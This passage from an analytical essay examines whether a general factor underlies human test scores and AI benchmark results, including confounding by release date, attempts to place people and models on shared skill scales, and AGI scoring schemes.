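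This evidence doesn't show what causes the correlations. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical summary, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly across different tests. *g* might be like a price index, which can be accurate and useful without causing any prices.

### One cause, or many processes that overlap

The simplest explanation is that *g* measures one real property of the brain. Spearman later called it mental energy, and others have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that these all matter to intelligence, but say researchers have not agreed that any one of them is the single cause.

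Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed that the correlations between test scores could arise without a general factor. Suppose the mind has ten independent processes, each with a variance of 1 across people. Each test score is the sum of five of these processes, picked at random, so it has a variance of 5. Each process in one test has a one-in-two chance of also being in another, so two tests share 2.5 processes on average. The covariance of two tests equals the number of processes they share, and their correlation is that number divided by 5. The average correlation is therefore 2.5 / 5, or 0.5.

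The leading component of ten such tests would account for about 55 per cent of the variance, which is typical of real batteries of human tests, but this example contains no general ability. One person might be strong in processes 1 to 5 and another in processes 6 to 10, and both could get the same overall score.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that test scores can appear to share a general factor when they don't. He designed ten imaginary tests and scored each by adding up a particular set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five. He and his students threw 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. He then applied Spearman's statistical check for a general factor, in which a perfect result is 1. The result was 1.04, which indicated a general factor even though Thomson had designed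 the tests without one. He calculated that even with a thousand boys, his correlations would have been indistinguishable from those produced by a true general factor.

Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is "a fiction". He had shown only that Spearman's method couldn't distinguish one general factor from many overlapping factors.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck later raised three objections to Thomson's account, which van der Maas and colleagues list. First, some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although they should use few processes. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while two similar tests, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill, although losing shared processes should harm many.

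Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he was trying to explain away. In the later versions of Thomson's theory, any process can contribute to any test, so Tredoux regards each process as a small piece of general ability. He also complains that Thomson never explained how the mind would divide a problem among its processes and combine the partial solutions.

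Tredoux is right that the random version needs processes with very wide uses. But the dice in the 1916 experiment weren't used that widely, since each counted towards at most half the tests. For a forecaster, the main difference between the two theories is that if general ability is a collection of independent pieces, nobody could raise every score by improving a single thing.

### Abilities that strengthen each other

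van der Maas and colleagues propose that mental processes help each other to develop. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. They compare the mind to a lake. If ecologists found that some lakes had cleaner water, more fish and more plants than others, they wouldn't need to assume a hidden "lake factor", because each of these things can support the others.

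In their model, each process grows until it levels off. The level it reaches, x, depends on its own limit, K, and on help from the other processes:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ, summed over every other process j

Here M is the strength of the help that process i gets from process j. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew each person's limits independently, so nothing in the model made all of one person's limits high. The final levels didn't correlate when M was zero, but when M was 0.05 for every pair, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. In a separate simulation, they set M to zero and gave each person correlated limits, as if one ability influenced them all, and got nearly the same result.

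The average limit was 3, but small boosts from 15 other processes added up to raise the average final level to 12. Raising one process's limit by 1 raises its own final level by about 1.14 and that of each other process by about 0.19. The pattern also held when the researchers let some processes hinder others.

The model accounts for some facts that a fixed general ability doesn't obviously explain. Children's test results in their first three years barely predict their results at 18, but results later in childhood predict them strongly. In the model, correlations also grow during development. When processes help others in their own group more than those in other groups, the model produces a hierarchy like Carroll's. However, the 2006 study tested only whether mutual help could produce these patterns, and didn't fit the model to real people's scores.

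Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, return to the idea that tests share processes, but in their theory the overlap isn't random. A vocabulary test and a mental rotation test use different specialised processes, but both also need general-purpose ones, such as keeping attention on the goal and ignoring distractions. Almost all tests correlate because these general-purpose processes are so widely needed. They can also act as bottlenecks. A person who loses track of a problem will fail it however good their spatial skills are, whereas in Thomson's model, which adds processes together, strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

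Correlations alone can't distinguish between all these explanations. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) found that a modern version of Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different things about how the brain works. Researchers can learn more by changing one process and observing the others. If training improved people's memory, other abilities would also improve over time under a mutual-help model, while under Thomson's model only scores on tests that use the trained process would rise. The human evidence so far supports *g* as a useful summary and a good predictor, but doesn't establish that it has a single cause.

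### Why *g* does not rank species

Even if *g* did have a single cause in people, that wouldn't show that all animals have a place on the same scale. The analysis only picks up differences between the people who took the tests. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, so this skill adds little to the differences in adults' scores, yet it is one of the clearest differences between people and chimpanzees.

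Two hypothetical species of bird take a test of memory for hidden food and a test with puzzle boxes. The first species averages 80 on memory and 40 on puzzles, and the second averages 40 and 80. Within each species the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.5, so each species has its own positive manifold. We can use it to pick out the cleverer birds within either species, but not to work out which species is cleverer. If we analyse equal numbers of both species together, the correlation becomes −0.7 and the general factor disappears.

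Researchers have not settled whether other animals have a general factor. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The Evolution of General Intelligence*, reviewed the research and found results consistent with one in rodents and primates. They cautioned that researchers still need to check whether it reflects general intelligence, especially in primates. Finding one factor among mice and another among monkeys would not rank mice against monkeys, because that requires comparing the species on the same tasks. If some primate species did better than others on all of these tasks, that would be good evidence for ranking those species on those tasks, but it would be little evidence about parrots or octopuses.

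In *Scala Naturae* (1969), named after the old "ladder of nature", Hodos and Campbell criticised the wider habit of ranking animals. Psychologists had been comparing fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if they were successive stages on the way to humans. But evolution is a branching tree, as Kelly also points out, so arranging living species by test score doesn't retrace the path by which human intelligence evolved. Psychologists can still test a rat and a monkey on the same problem, but the criticism removes one reason to think that there is a natural scale on which to rank them.

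Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence belongs to an animal together with its surroundings, since the same animal may succeed in one setting and fail in another. They think comparisons across ecological niches are difficult at best and possibly incoherent. This seems too strong as a general rule, because one species could outperform another in every setting that either lives in. But where success does vary by setting, a species' score depends on where it is tested, and a single score doesn't show this.

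Yudkowsky's line runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to the village idiot and Einstein. Human test scores cover only the stretch between the two people, and they measure each person only relative to other people. So we can't use them to compare the length of that stretch with the distance from mouse to chimpanzee.

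## Do AI systems' test scores fall along one dimension, and why?

Researchers looking for a general factor in AI use much the same statistics as Spearman, but they analyze AI models' benchmark scores instead of schoolboys' examination results. Most of these models are large language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text. If one component accounts for most of the differences between the models' scores, researchers can reconstruct most of a model's results from a single number. That pattern could come from one underlying ability, or from developers improving many separate abilities at once.

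### Early studies

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford (Kearns, 2025), reviews three early attempts to find the dimensions behind benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models with 410 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors overlapped, as comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to their small sample.

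Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 AI models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The models' scores on twelve tests didn't fit categories borrowed from research on people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They did fit a simpler statistical model with one general factor, which accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The tests correlated with one another at 0.73 on average. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what the tests measured "achievement" rather than intelligence, because the results looked like acquired knowledge and showed little sign of fluid reasoning.

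Ruan and colleagues (2024) were more interested in predicting models' performance than explaining it. Developers already used "scaling laws" to predict performance from a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Ruan and colleagues instead summarised 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks with three components, and used those to predict performance on harder tasks. The first component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance and all three for 96.7 per cent. Even when fitted only to weaker models, these "observational scaling laws" predicted stronger models' scores more accurately than size or computing power did.

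### One large factor and some small ones

Newer studies with more capable models have also found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests models from many developers. It chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size. One factor met this test, and it accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.

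In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 copy of the same organisation's leaderboard, which had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations. Each configuration is a model set to do a certain amount of reasoning before it answers. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools, and the other eight include tests of academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the leading component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance. The work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

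Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern when it compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

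The general factor is smaller in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a component analysis from late 2025. The first component accounted for only about half the variance, though every benchmark contributed positively to it. The analysis covered a wider range of tests than the other studies, including video questions, computer games and controlling a desktop computer. Most models had not taken most of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. Because of the wider range of tests and the estimated scores, its figure isn't directly comparable with the 75 or 79 per cent in the other studies.

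Epoch AI also found a second component, barely larger than random data would produce, and named it "Claudiness". Models scored high on it if they did well at "agentic" tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions on its own, and badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

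Analysts disagree about how many further dimensions there are, partly because they use different counting rules and samples. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Zhu, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a less strict rule than parallel analysis. Kearns used parallel analysis and still kept five factors, but he had thousands of models, and in a large sample even a small factor can be distinguished from chance. *BenchScope* (2026) examined the individual questions in coding benchmarks and found that only the first two components reappeared reliably across different subsets of models.

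Zhu shows how a dataset can appear to have one dimension by one test and several by another. In parallel analysis, his second factor had a size of 0.91, well below the threshold of 1.57. He then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For the four work benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, while a summary with three factors explained 81 per cent. Three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. Methods based on decision trees did better with the single average, but they were less accurate overall. So one number captures most of the information, and there is probably some further structure that is too weak to pass a strict threshold with 96 configurations.

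A model's scores on a few benchmarks predict its other scores quite well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method that estimates a model's scores on other benchmarks from its scores on five, with a median error of 3.93 points. In a separate experiment with hidden scores, the method put two models in the right order 92.1 per cent of the time when they were at least five points apart on a benchmark. But many models had already been tested on these benchmarks, so the results don't measure how well anyone could predict scores on a new kind of test.

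### Why models released years apart agree on almost every test

AI developers try to make each model better than the last, so newer models score higher than older ones on most tests. This alone can produce a strong general factor.

Suppose testers give ten models from 2021 and ten from 2025 a chemistry test and a French grammar test. The 2021 models average 30 on each test and the 2025 models average 70. Within each year the scores have a standard deviation of 5 and don't correlate at all, so a model that is good at chemistry for its year is no more likely than others from that year to be good at French. The gap between the two years alone makes the tests correlate at 0.94 across all twenty models, and one component accounts for 97 per cent of the variance.

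*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that newer models tend to be more capable, with a rank correlation of 0.880 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks depend on how long a period its models cover. METR, another organisation that evaluates AI, has time-horizon scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in about the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

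To remove the effect of release date, researchers calculate the expected score on each benchmark for a model released on a given day. They then analyse only how far each model is above or below that score. Krakauer and Zhu both did this. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size. Larger models, like newer ones, tend to be better at everything.

| Study | Models | Adjustment | Measure | Before | After |
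|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | Model size | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 | Release date | Leading component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The general factor became weaker in all three studies, but most of it remained. Zhu's estimate of the change, a fall of 15 points, is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, and the fall was 24 points when he counted each model once instead of once per setting.

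What remains after adjusting for date could come from something other than a common ability. Developers often release a large and a small version of a model on the same day, and the large version usually does better on every test. Adjusting for date doesn't remove that difference, just as adjusting for size doesn't remove differences between years. Zhu adjusted for both date and the computing power used in training on the 58 configurations for which he had both figures. The first factor's share fell by 9.3 points, less than the 16.5 points from adjusting for date alone. He suggests that the two variables overlap because later models tend to be larger.

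Kearns makes the strongest claim about model size. The AI models he studied took 19 sets of puzzles from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on two sets that involve looking up facts in a list correlated at 0.93, while scores on judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. When he analysed the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. He argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size, and proposes a statistical model that includes size explicitly. In that model, two large factors account for 41 and 36 per cent.

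However, his own comparison suggests that the single dominant factor split because he transformed the scores. Before fitting his new model, he adjusted them to allow for lucky guesses and for levelling off near the top. When he analysed the transformed scores without size, he got almost the same two factors, at 41 and 37 per cent, and both still correlate with size. His results show that size accounts for part of the correlation between tests, but they don't show that it accounts for the dominant factor.

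Whether to remove the time trend depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know if AI will improve in all areas next year should leave it in because, as Zhu points out, the trend includes real progress. Someone looking for a single ability behind the scores has to remove it, since any two skills that improve over the same years will correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

### Did the general factor weaken in 2024?

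Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. His main analysis uses the 19 models that had scores on all five of these benchmarks:

- MMLU, which tests general knowledge
- GSM8K, which has school arithmetic problems
- MATH, which has competition mathematics
- HumanEval, which tests writing computer code
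- GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions

The leading component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, and for 77 per cent after he removed the time trend.

He then divided the models into periods and analysed each period separately, leaving out GPQA so that more models had complete scores. The leading component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent from April to September 2024, and 64 per cent after that. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all trained larger models on more data, and later began to specialise. Some built reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before they answer, and others concentrated on code or tool use.

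The 64 per cent figure is very weak evidence, because the last period has only four models. If four models got random scores on four tests, the leading component would still account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because scores from so few models always show some strong pattern by chance. The first half of the "rise and fall" is just as uncertain, because Krakauer's figure of 79 per cent for the years before March 2023 comes from only three models. He calls the results provisional and says the last period is too small to test.

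Another problem is saturation, which happens when the best models all score close to the maximum. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives a later example, in which the top five models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench were only 1.3 percentage points apart there but 9.1 points apart on GPQA. When differences are this small, random error makes up a larger share of them, and correlations fall.

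Test scores can become less correlated when models crowd together near the top of every test, even if the underlying abilities remain as closely related as before. Suppose the models' true abilities on four tests all correlate at 0.9, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured scores correlate at 0.87, and the leading component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. If crowding reduces the standard deviation of the true scores to 2 points, the measured correlation drops to 0.45 and the leading component's share to 59 per cent. By late 2024 the best models had very high scores on several of Krakauer's older benchmarks, so crowding may explain some of the fall he reports.

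Krakauer also reports that a second component became important in the last period. He gives its eigenvalue, a measure of its size, as 1.88, and he uses the common rule of thumb that a component matters if its eigenvalue is above 1. His method of standardising scores seems to inflate the eigenvalue in small samples, but on the scale he uses in his appendix it would still be about 1.41. However, the rule is lenient, and when he applied parallel analysis to the two middle periods, the second component was no larger than chance would produce. He couldn't apply parallel analysis to the last period because there were too few models.

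His better evidence comes from the five benchmarks including GPQA, which was less saturated. The leading component's share fell from 92 per cent to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Each period is short, so the time trend has little effect. But with only seven models, two tests that truly correlate at 0.9 can easily show a correlation of 0.5 or 0.99, so the fall could be due to chance.

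Krakauer's cumulative analysis shows much less change. He added the models one at a time in order of release, recalculating after each. The leading component's share on four benchmarks peaked at 95.5 per cent in early 2024 and ended at 93.3 per cent. One dimension still describes the whole set of models very well, but the analysis can't rule out a change among the newest ones, because the early models stay in the sample. They score far below the later ones on everything, which keeps the correlations high.

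After removing the leading component from the scores, Krakauer finds that most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative. He takes this as a sign that models improve at one thing at the expense of another, but removing the component would make the correlations negative anyway. If we subtract each student's average mark from all of that student's marks, a good result in one subject has to be balanced by worse results in others, even if the subjects don't compete for the student's time. With five tests of about equal weight, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

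Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still correlated, as were scores on school arithmetic and coding. This suggests two clusters of skills under the general factor, though only tentatively, since the sample has just 19 models. In the two middle periods, the correlation between mathematics and science dropped from 0.92 to 0.13, while the split between school arithmetic and science hardly changed.

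In Zhu's data from July 2026, one component still accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance, much more than we would expect if the general factor had been weakening quickly since 2024. However, his configurations span a range of release dates, so the time trend raises his figure too.

### Deep ability or broad investment

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would dominate benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, so any improvement makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and developers have to do completely different work to improve each one. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work and the scores rise together.

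Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The contingent world resembles Thomson's dice experiment, in which many independent causes produced what looked like a general factor. Even the correlation between models released at the same time fits both worlds, because a developer with more money and computing power can build a stronger underlying ability but can also train its model on more separate skills.

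The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else, so progress at Go did not bring progress at other tasks. Early large language models were closer to the deep world. Developers trained them only to predict the next word in a wide range of text, yet the models began to outperform specialised programs on many language tasks.

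Epoch AI thinks the Claudiness component is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became excellent at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers couldn't shape their models this way if there were only one ability to improve. But the evidence is weak, because the component barely stands out from random data.

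Developers' spending may be better evidence. They pay heavily for specialised training material, including simulated workplaces where a model is rewarded for completing tasks from one industry. They would have less reason to do this if general training were enough. But as Epoch AI notes, a model that practises accounting might also get better at law, so this spending doesn't rule out a lot of transfer between skills.

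The truth could also lie between the two. For example, training on code might help a model with logic but not with reading a map. In van der Maas and colleagues' model of human intelligence, separate processes strengthen each other, and partial help of this kind can produce a general factor. Developers can test this more directly than psychologists can. They can take two copies of a model, train one on a single skill, and compare them on everything else.

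### What a new, unusual test would show

Epoch AI also suggests testing models on a skill that developers haven't trained them for, to see whether the results line up with general capability. In the deep world, the models that lead on ordinary benchmarks should also lead on the new test, and each generation should do better than the last even though nobody was trying to improve that skill. In the contingent world, the ranking on the new test should have little to do with the usual one, and scores should stay about the same until developers start training for it.

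Release dates would be less of a problem with tests of skills that nobody worked on than with ordinary benchmarks. Developers worked on coding throughout 2021 to 2025, so a rise in coding scores over that period could come from that work or from improvements in other skills carrying over. A similar rise in a skill that nobody worked on would be evidence that improvements do carry over.

Such a test is hard to find because companies don't disclose everything they use in training, so outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them. A collection of well-known "unusual" tests could therefore understate how well general capability carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

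Haznitrama and colleagues made a partial attempt by adapting three tests that psychologists use to study specific mental functions in people. In Raven's matrices, test-takers work out which shape completes a pattern. In the spatial working memory test, they search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they have ruled out. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, they have to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Ten models took text and picture versions of the tests. Their average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts.

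In the same study, however, scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Most models did worse on tasks in pictures than in text, whereas people did much better on Raven's matrices in pictures (about 81 per cent correct) than in text (about 44 per cent). A general ability to spot patterns should help with both versions, so the models seem to need something extra to apply it to images. The picture version did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, but only six models were tested on both.

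Ten models are too few to settle the matter, since a measured correlation of 0.09 is then compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. Haznitrama and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning for two of the models on Raven's matrices because those models kept running out of space to answer, which may have changed how the models ranked. The tests also aren't clearly unusual. All three are decades old, so descriptions of them are probably common in the models' training text, even though Haznitrama and colleagues generated many new items.

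Differences in preparation can also hide an ability that models share. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares GSM8K with MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. At first the two tests ranked the models differently. After every model practiced briefly on each test, the rankings agreed much more closely, so some of the original disagreement came from how familiar each model was with the type of question. This is evidence for a common ability within mathematics, but two mathematics tests can't show whether a common ability also underlies mathematics and, say, reading images.

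If the world is mostly deep, forecasters can use progress on today's benchmarks to predict progress on untested skills. If it is mostly contingent, Epoch AI still expects broad improvement, because developers have the money and methods to work on everything at once. But developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, and broad progress would last only as long as investment kept growing. A skill that nobody paid to develop would lag behind, even if the average score rose quickly.

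## Can people and AI systems be placed on the same scale?

### Two opposite orderings

People and AI models tend to do well on different tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, people who had or were studying for PhDs in other fields scored 22 per cent, slightly less than the 25 per cent they could expect from guessing. The best AI models score about 95 per cent. But on ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, science and engineering graduates scored 98 per cent, and on another puzzle test three volunteers got almost everything right. Many AI models have done badly on both puzzle tests.

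A single score for each test-taker can't reproduce both results. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmark results into one score per model, and a higher score means we should expect better results on every benchmark. If we placed the PhDs above the models on this index, we would wrongly expect the PhDs to do better on science, and if we placed them below, we would wrongly expect them to do worse on puzzles.

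The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab faced this problem when it added human results to Epoch AI's scale. To get a single ranking, it left out benchmarks that people find easy, which removed much of the evidence in people's favour. A model at "domain expert" level on this scale had matched experts' accuracy only on the remaining closed-ended tasks.

### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026, the lab published a new version with four skills. Its test-takers are AI models, with a separate entry for each reasoning setting, and nine groups of people. These range from average people, through "skilled generalists" (capable people without special training in the subject), to domain experts and committees of experts. The expected score of a test-taker on a benchmark has roughly this form:

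score = c + (1 − c) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

- **a₁ to a₄** are the test-taker's levels on the four skills.
- **w₁ to w₄** are the benchmark's weights, which are all positive and give the importance of each skill.
- **d** is the benchmark's difficulty.
- **c** is the score that guessing would earn.
- **S** is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives one half when the weighted skills exactly equal the difficulty.

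Suppose only puzzle-solving and science matter. A person has a level of 1 in puzzle-solving and −1 in science, and an AI model has the reverse. A puzzle test gives puzzle-solving a weight of 2 and science a weight of 0, with a difficulty of 0 and no credit for guessing. The person scores 88 per cent and the model 12. A four-option science test swaps the weights and keeps the same difficulty. The person scores 34 per cent on it and the model 91, so two skills are enough for the ranking to reverse between tests.

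The lab estimated the skills and weights from the scores, and named each skill after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it | The best AI models compared with people, end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, including ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 | Above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, advanced mathematics, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
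| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and paid remote work | Near skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and everyday knowledge | Below people, but no current frontier model has taken the main tests |

The scientific result is less impressive than it looks. The best model scored 81 per cent on the hazardous chemistry questions, compared with 43 per cent for chemists with PhDs, but every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups on this skill, including models that nobody would trust to run a laboratory. The lab concludes that these benchmarks mostly reward wide recall across a field.

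People's lead on legacy question answering is even less informative. Developers have not run the eight benchmarks that best define this skill on any model newer than mid-2024, and most of the last models they tested already scored around 90 per cent. The lab can only use the trend in earlier versions to guess how today's models would score.

### How much depends on assumptions

Only 6 per cent of the cells in the lab's table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and test-takers have about six scores each on average. Average people mostly took easy tests and experts mostly took hard ones, so there are few direct comparisons between them. With so many gaps, very different combinations of skills and weights fit the scores equally well. When the lab repeated the calculation, it got two different sets of skills.

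The lab therefore added two assumptions. It required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last, and improve more after a longer gap, although the data could outweigh this assumption. All the runs agreed on the four skills only with both assumptions.

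Experts therefore rank above generalists partly because of an assumption the lab made. The assumption is reasonable for science, but it is less clear why a chemist should be at least as good at abstract puzzles as a capable person from another field. The "domain expert" is also a composite of different specialists. Chemists took the chemistry tests and biologists took the biology tests, so the composite has more kinds of expertise than any one of them.

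Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six and fitted the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data which placement is right. In the six runs, the best AI has probably passed average people on fluid intelligence and is on course to pass committees of experts on agentic capabilities by mid-2027. In the other four, the best AI is still below average people on fluid intelligence but is about to pass every human group on agentic capabilities.

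More human test results would help, because some of the current ones are based on very little evidence. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the skilled generalists' score of 40 per cent comes from one computer science PhD student who doesn't especially like mathematics, and the experts' score of 90 per cent comes from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On two tests of finance and law, the experts' score is how often they agreed with each other.

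The four-skill version was still much better than a one-number version at predicting scores the lab had held back, by about 30 standard errors. This is good evidence that one number loses information. But most of the test-takers are AI models, so it is much weaker evidence that the lab has placed people correctly.

People and models with the same score can also have different difficulties. Haznitrama and colleagues gave 11 people the box-searching test of spatial working memory that they gave to AI models. People scored 0.88 out of 1 on the harder picture version without a record of their moves. They scored about 0.98 across all versions when they had a record, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had a full record, but several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received a text description, even though the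 text contained no new information. More memory might therefore help a person who scores 0.6 but not a model with the same score.

### A score out of 100 for general intelligence

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult. They group these abilities into ten categories, based on the hierarchy that Carroll and later psychologists found in human test results, instead of estimating the categories from AI scores. Each category has its own tasks and counts for 10 points, and a system that reaches 100 is an AGI.

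| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

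The total more than doubled between the two models, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all. Both models scored zero on one of these, long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from new experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also say that weighting the abilities equally is only one reasonable choice.

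The maximum score for each ability is 10, so a system that proves new theorems gets no more for mathematics than GPT-5 does. This stops superhuman strengths from making up for weaknesses, so a score of 100 means that the system is at least as good as a well-educated adult at everything on the list. Scores below 100 are harder to interpret. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 don't qualify as AGI under this definition, because it requires them to match a well-educated adult on every ability.

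*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) tries to correct the total by penalising uneven scores. It calculates a range of averages, from the ordinary mean through the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) to one that penalises low scores more heavily, and then averages the results. GPT-5 falls from 58 (one point above the published total) to 24, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7.

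Fourati's score shows that something is wrong, but its exact value means little. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using 1 per cent instead raises it to about 39, without any change in what GPT-5 can remember.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their paper describes how developers work around poor long-term memory by letting a model keep a very long record in its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. But a workaround can also make an AI system much more capable in practice, as happened on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

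### How quickly one gap closed

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan their moves. People can solve every game, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two later leading models.

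In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way, and it carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

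These memory features made a bigger difference than extra reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the standard harness and 96.7 per cent on the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, according to Noqta.

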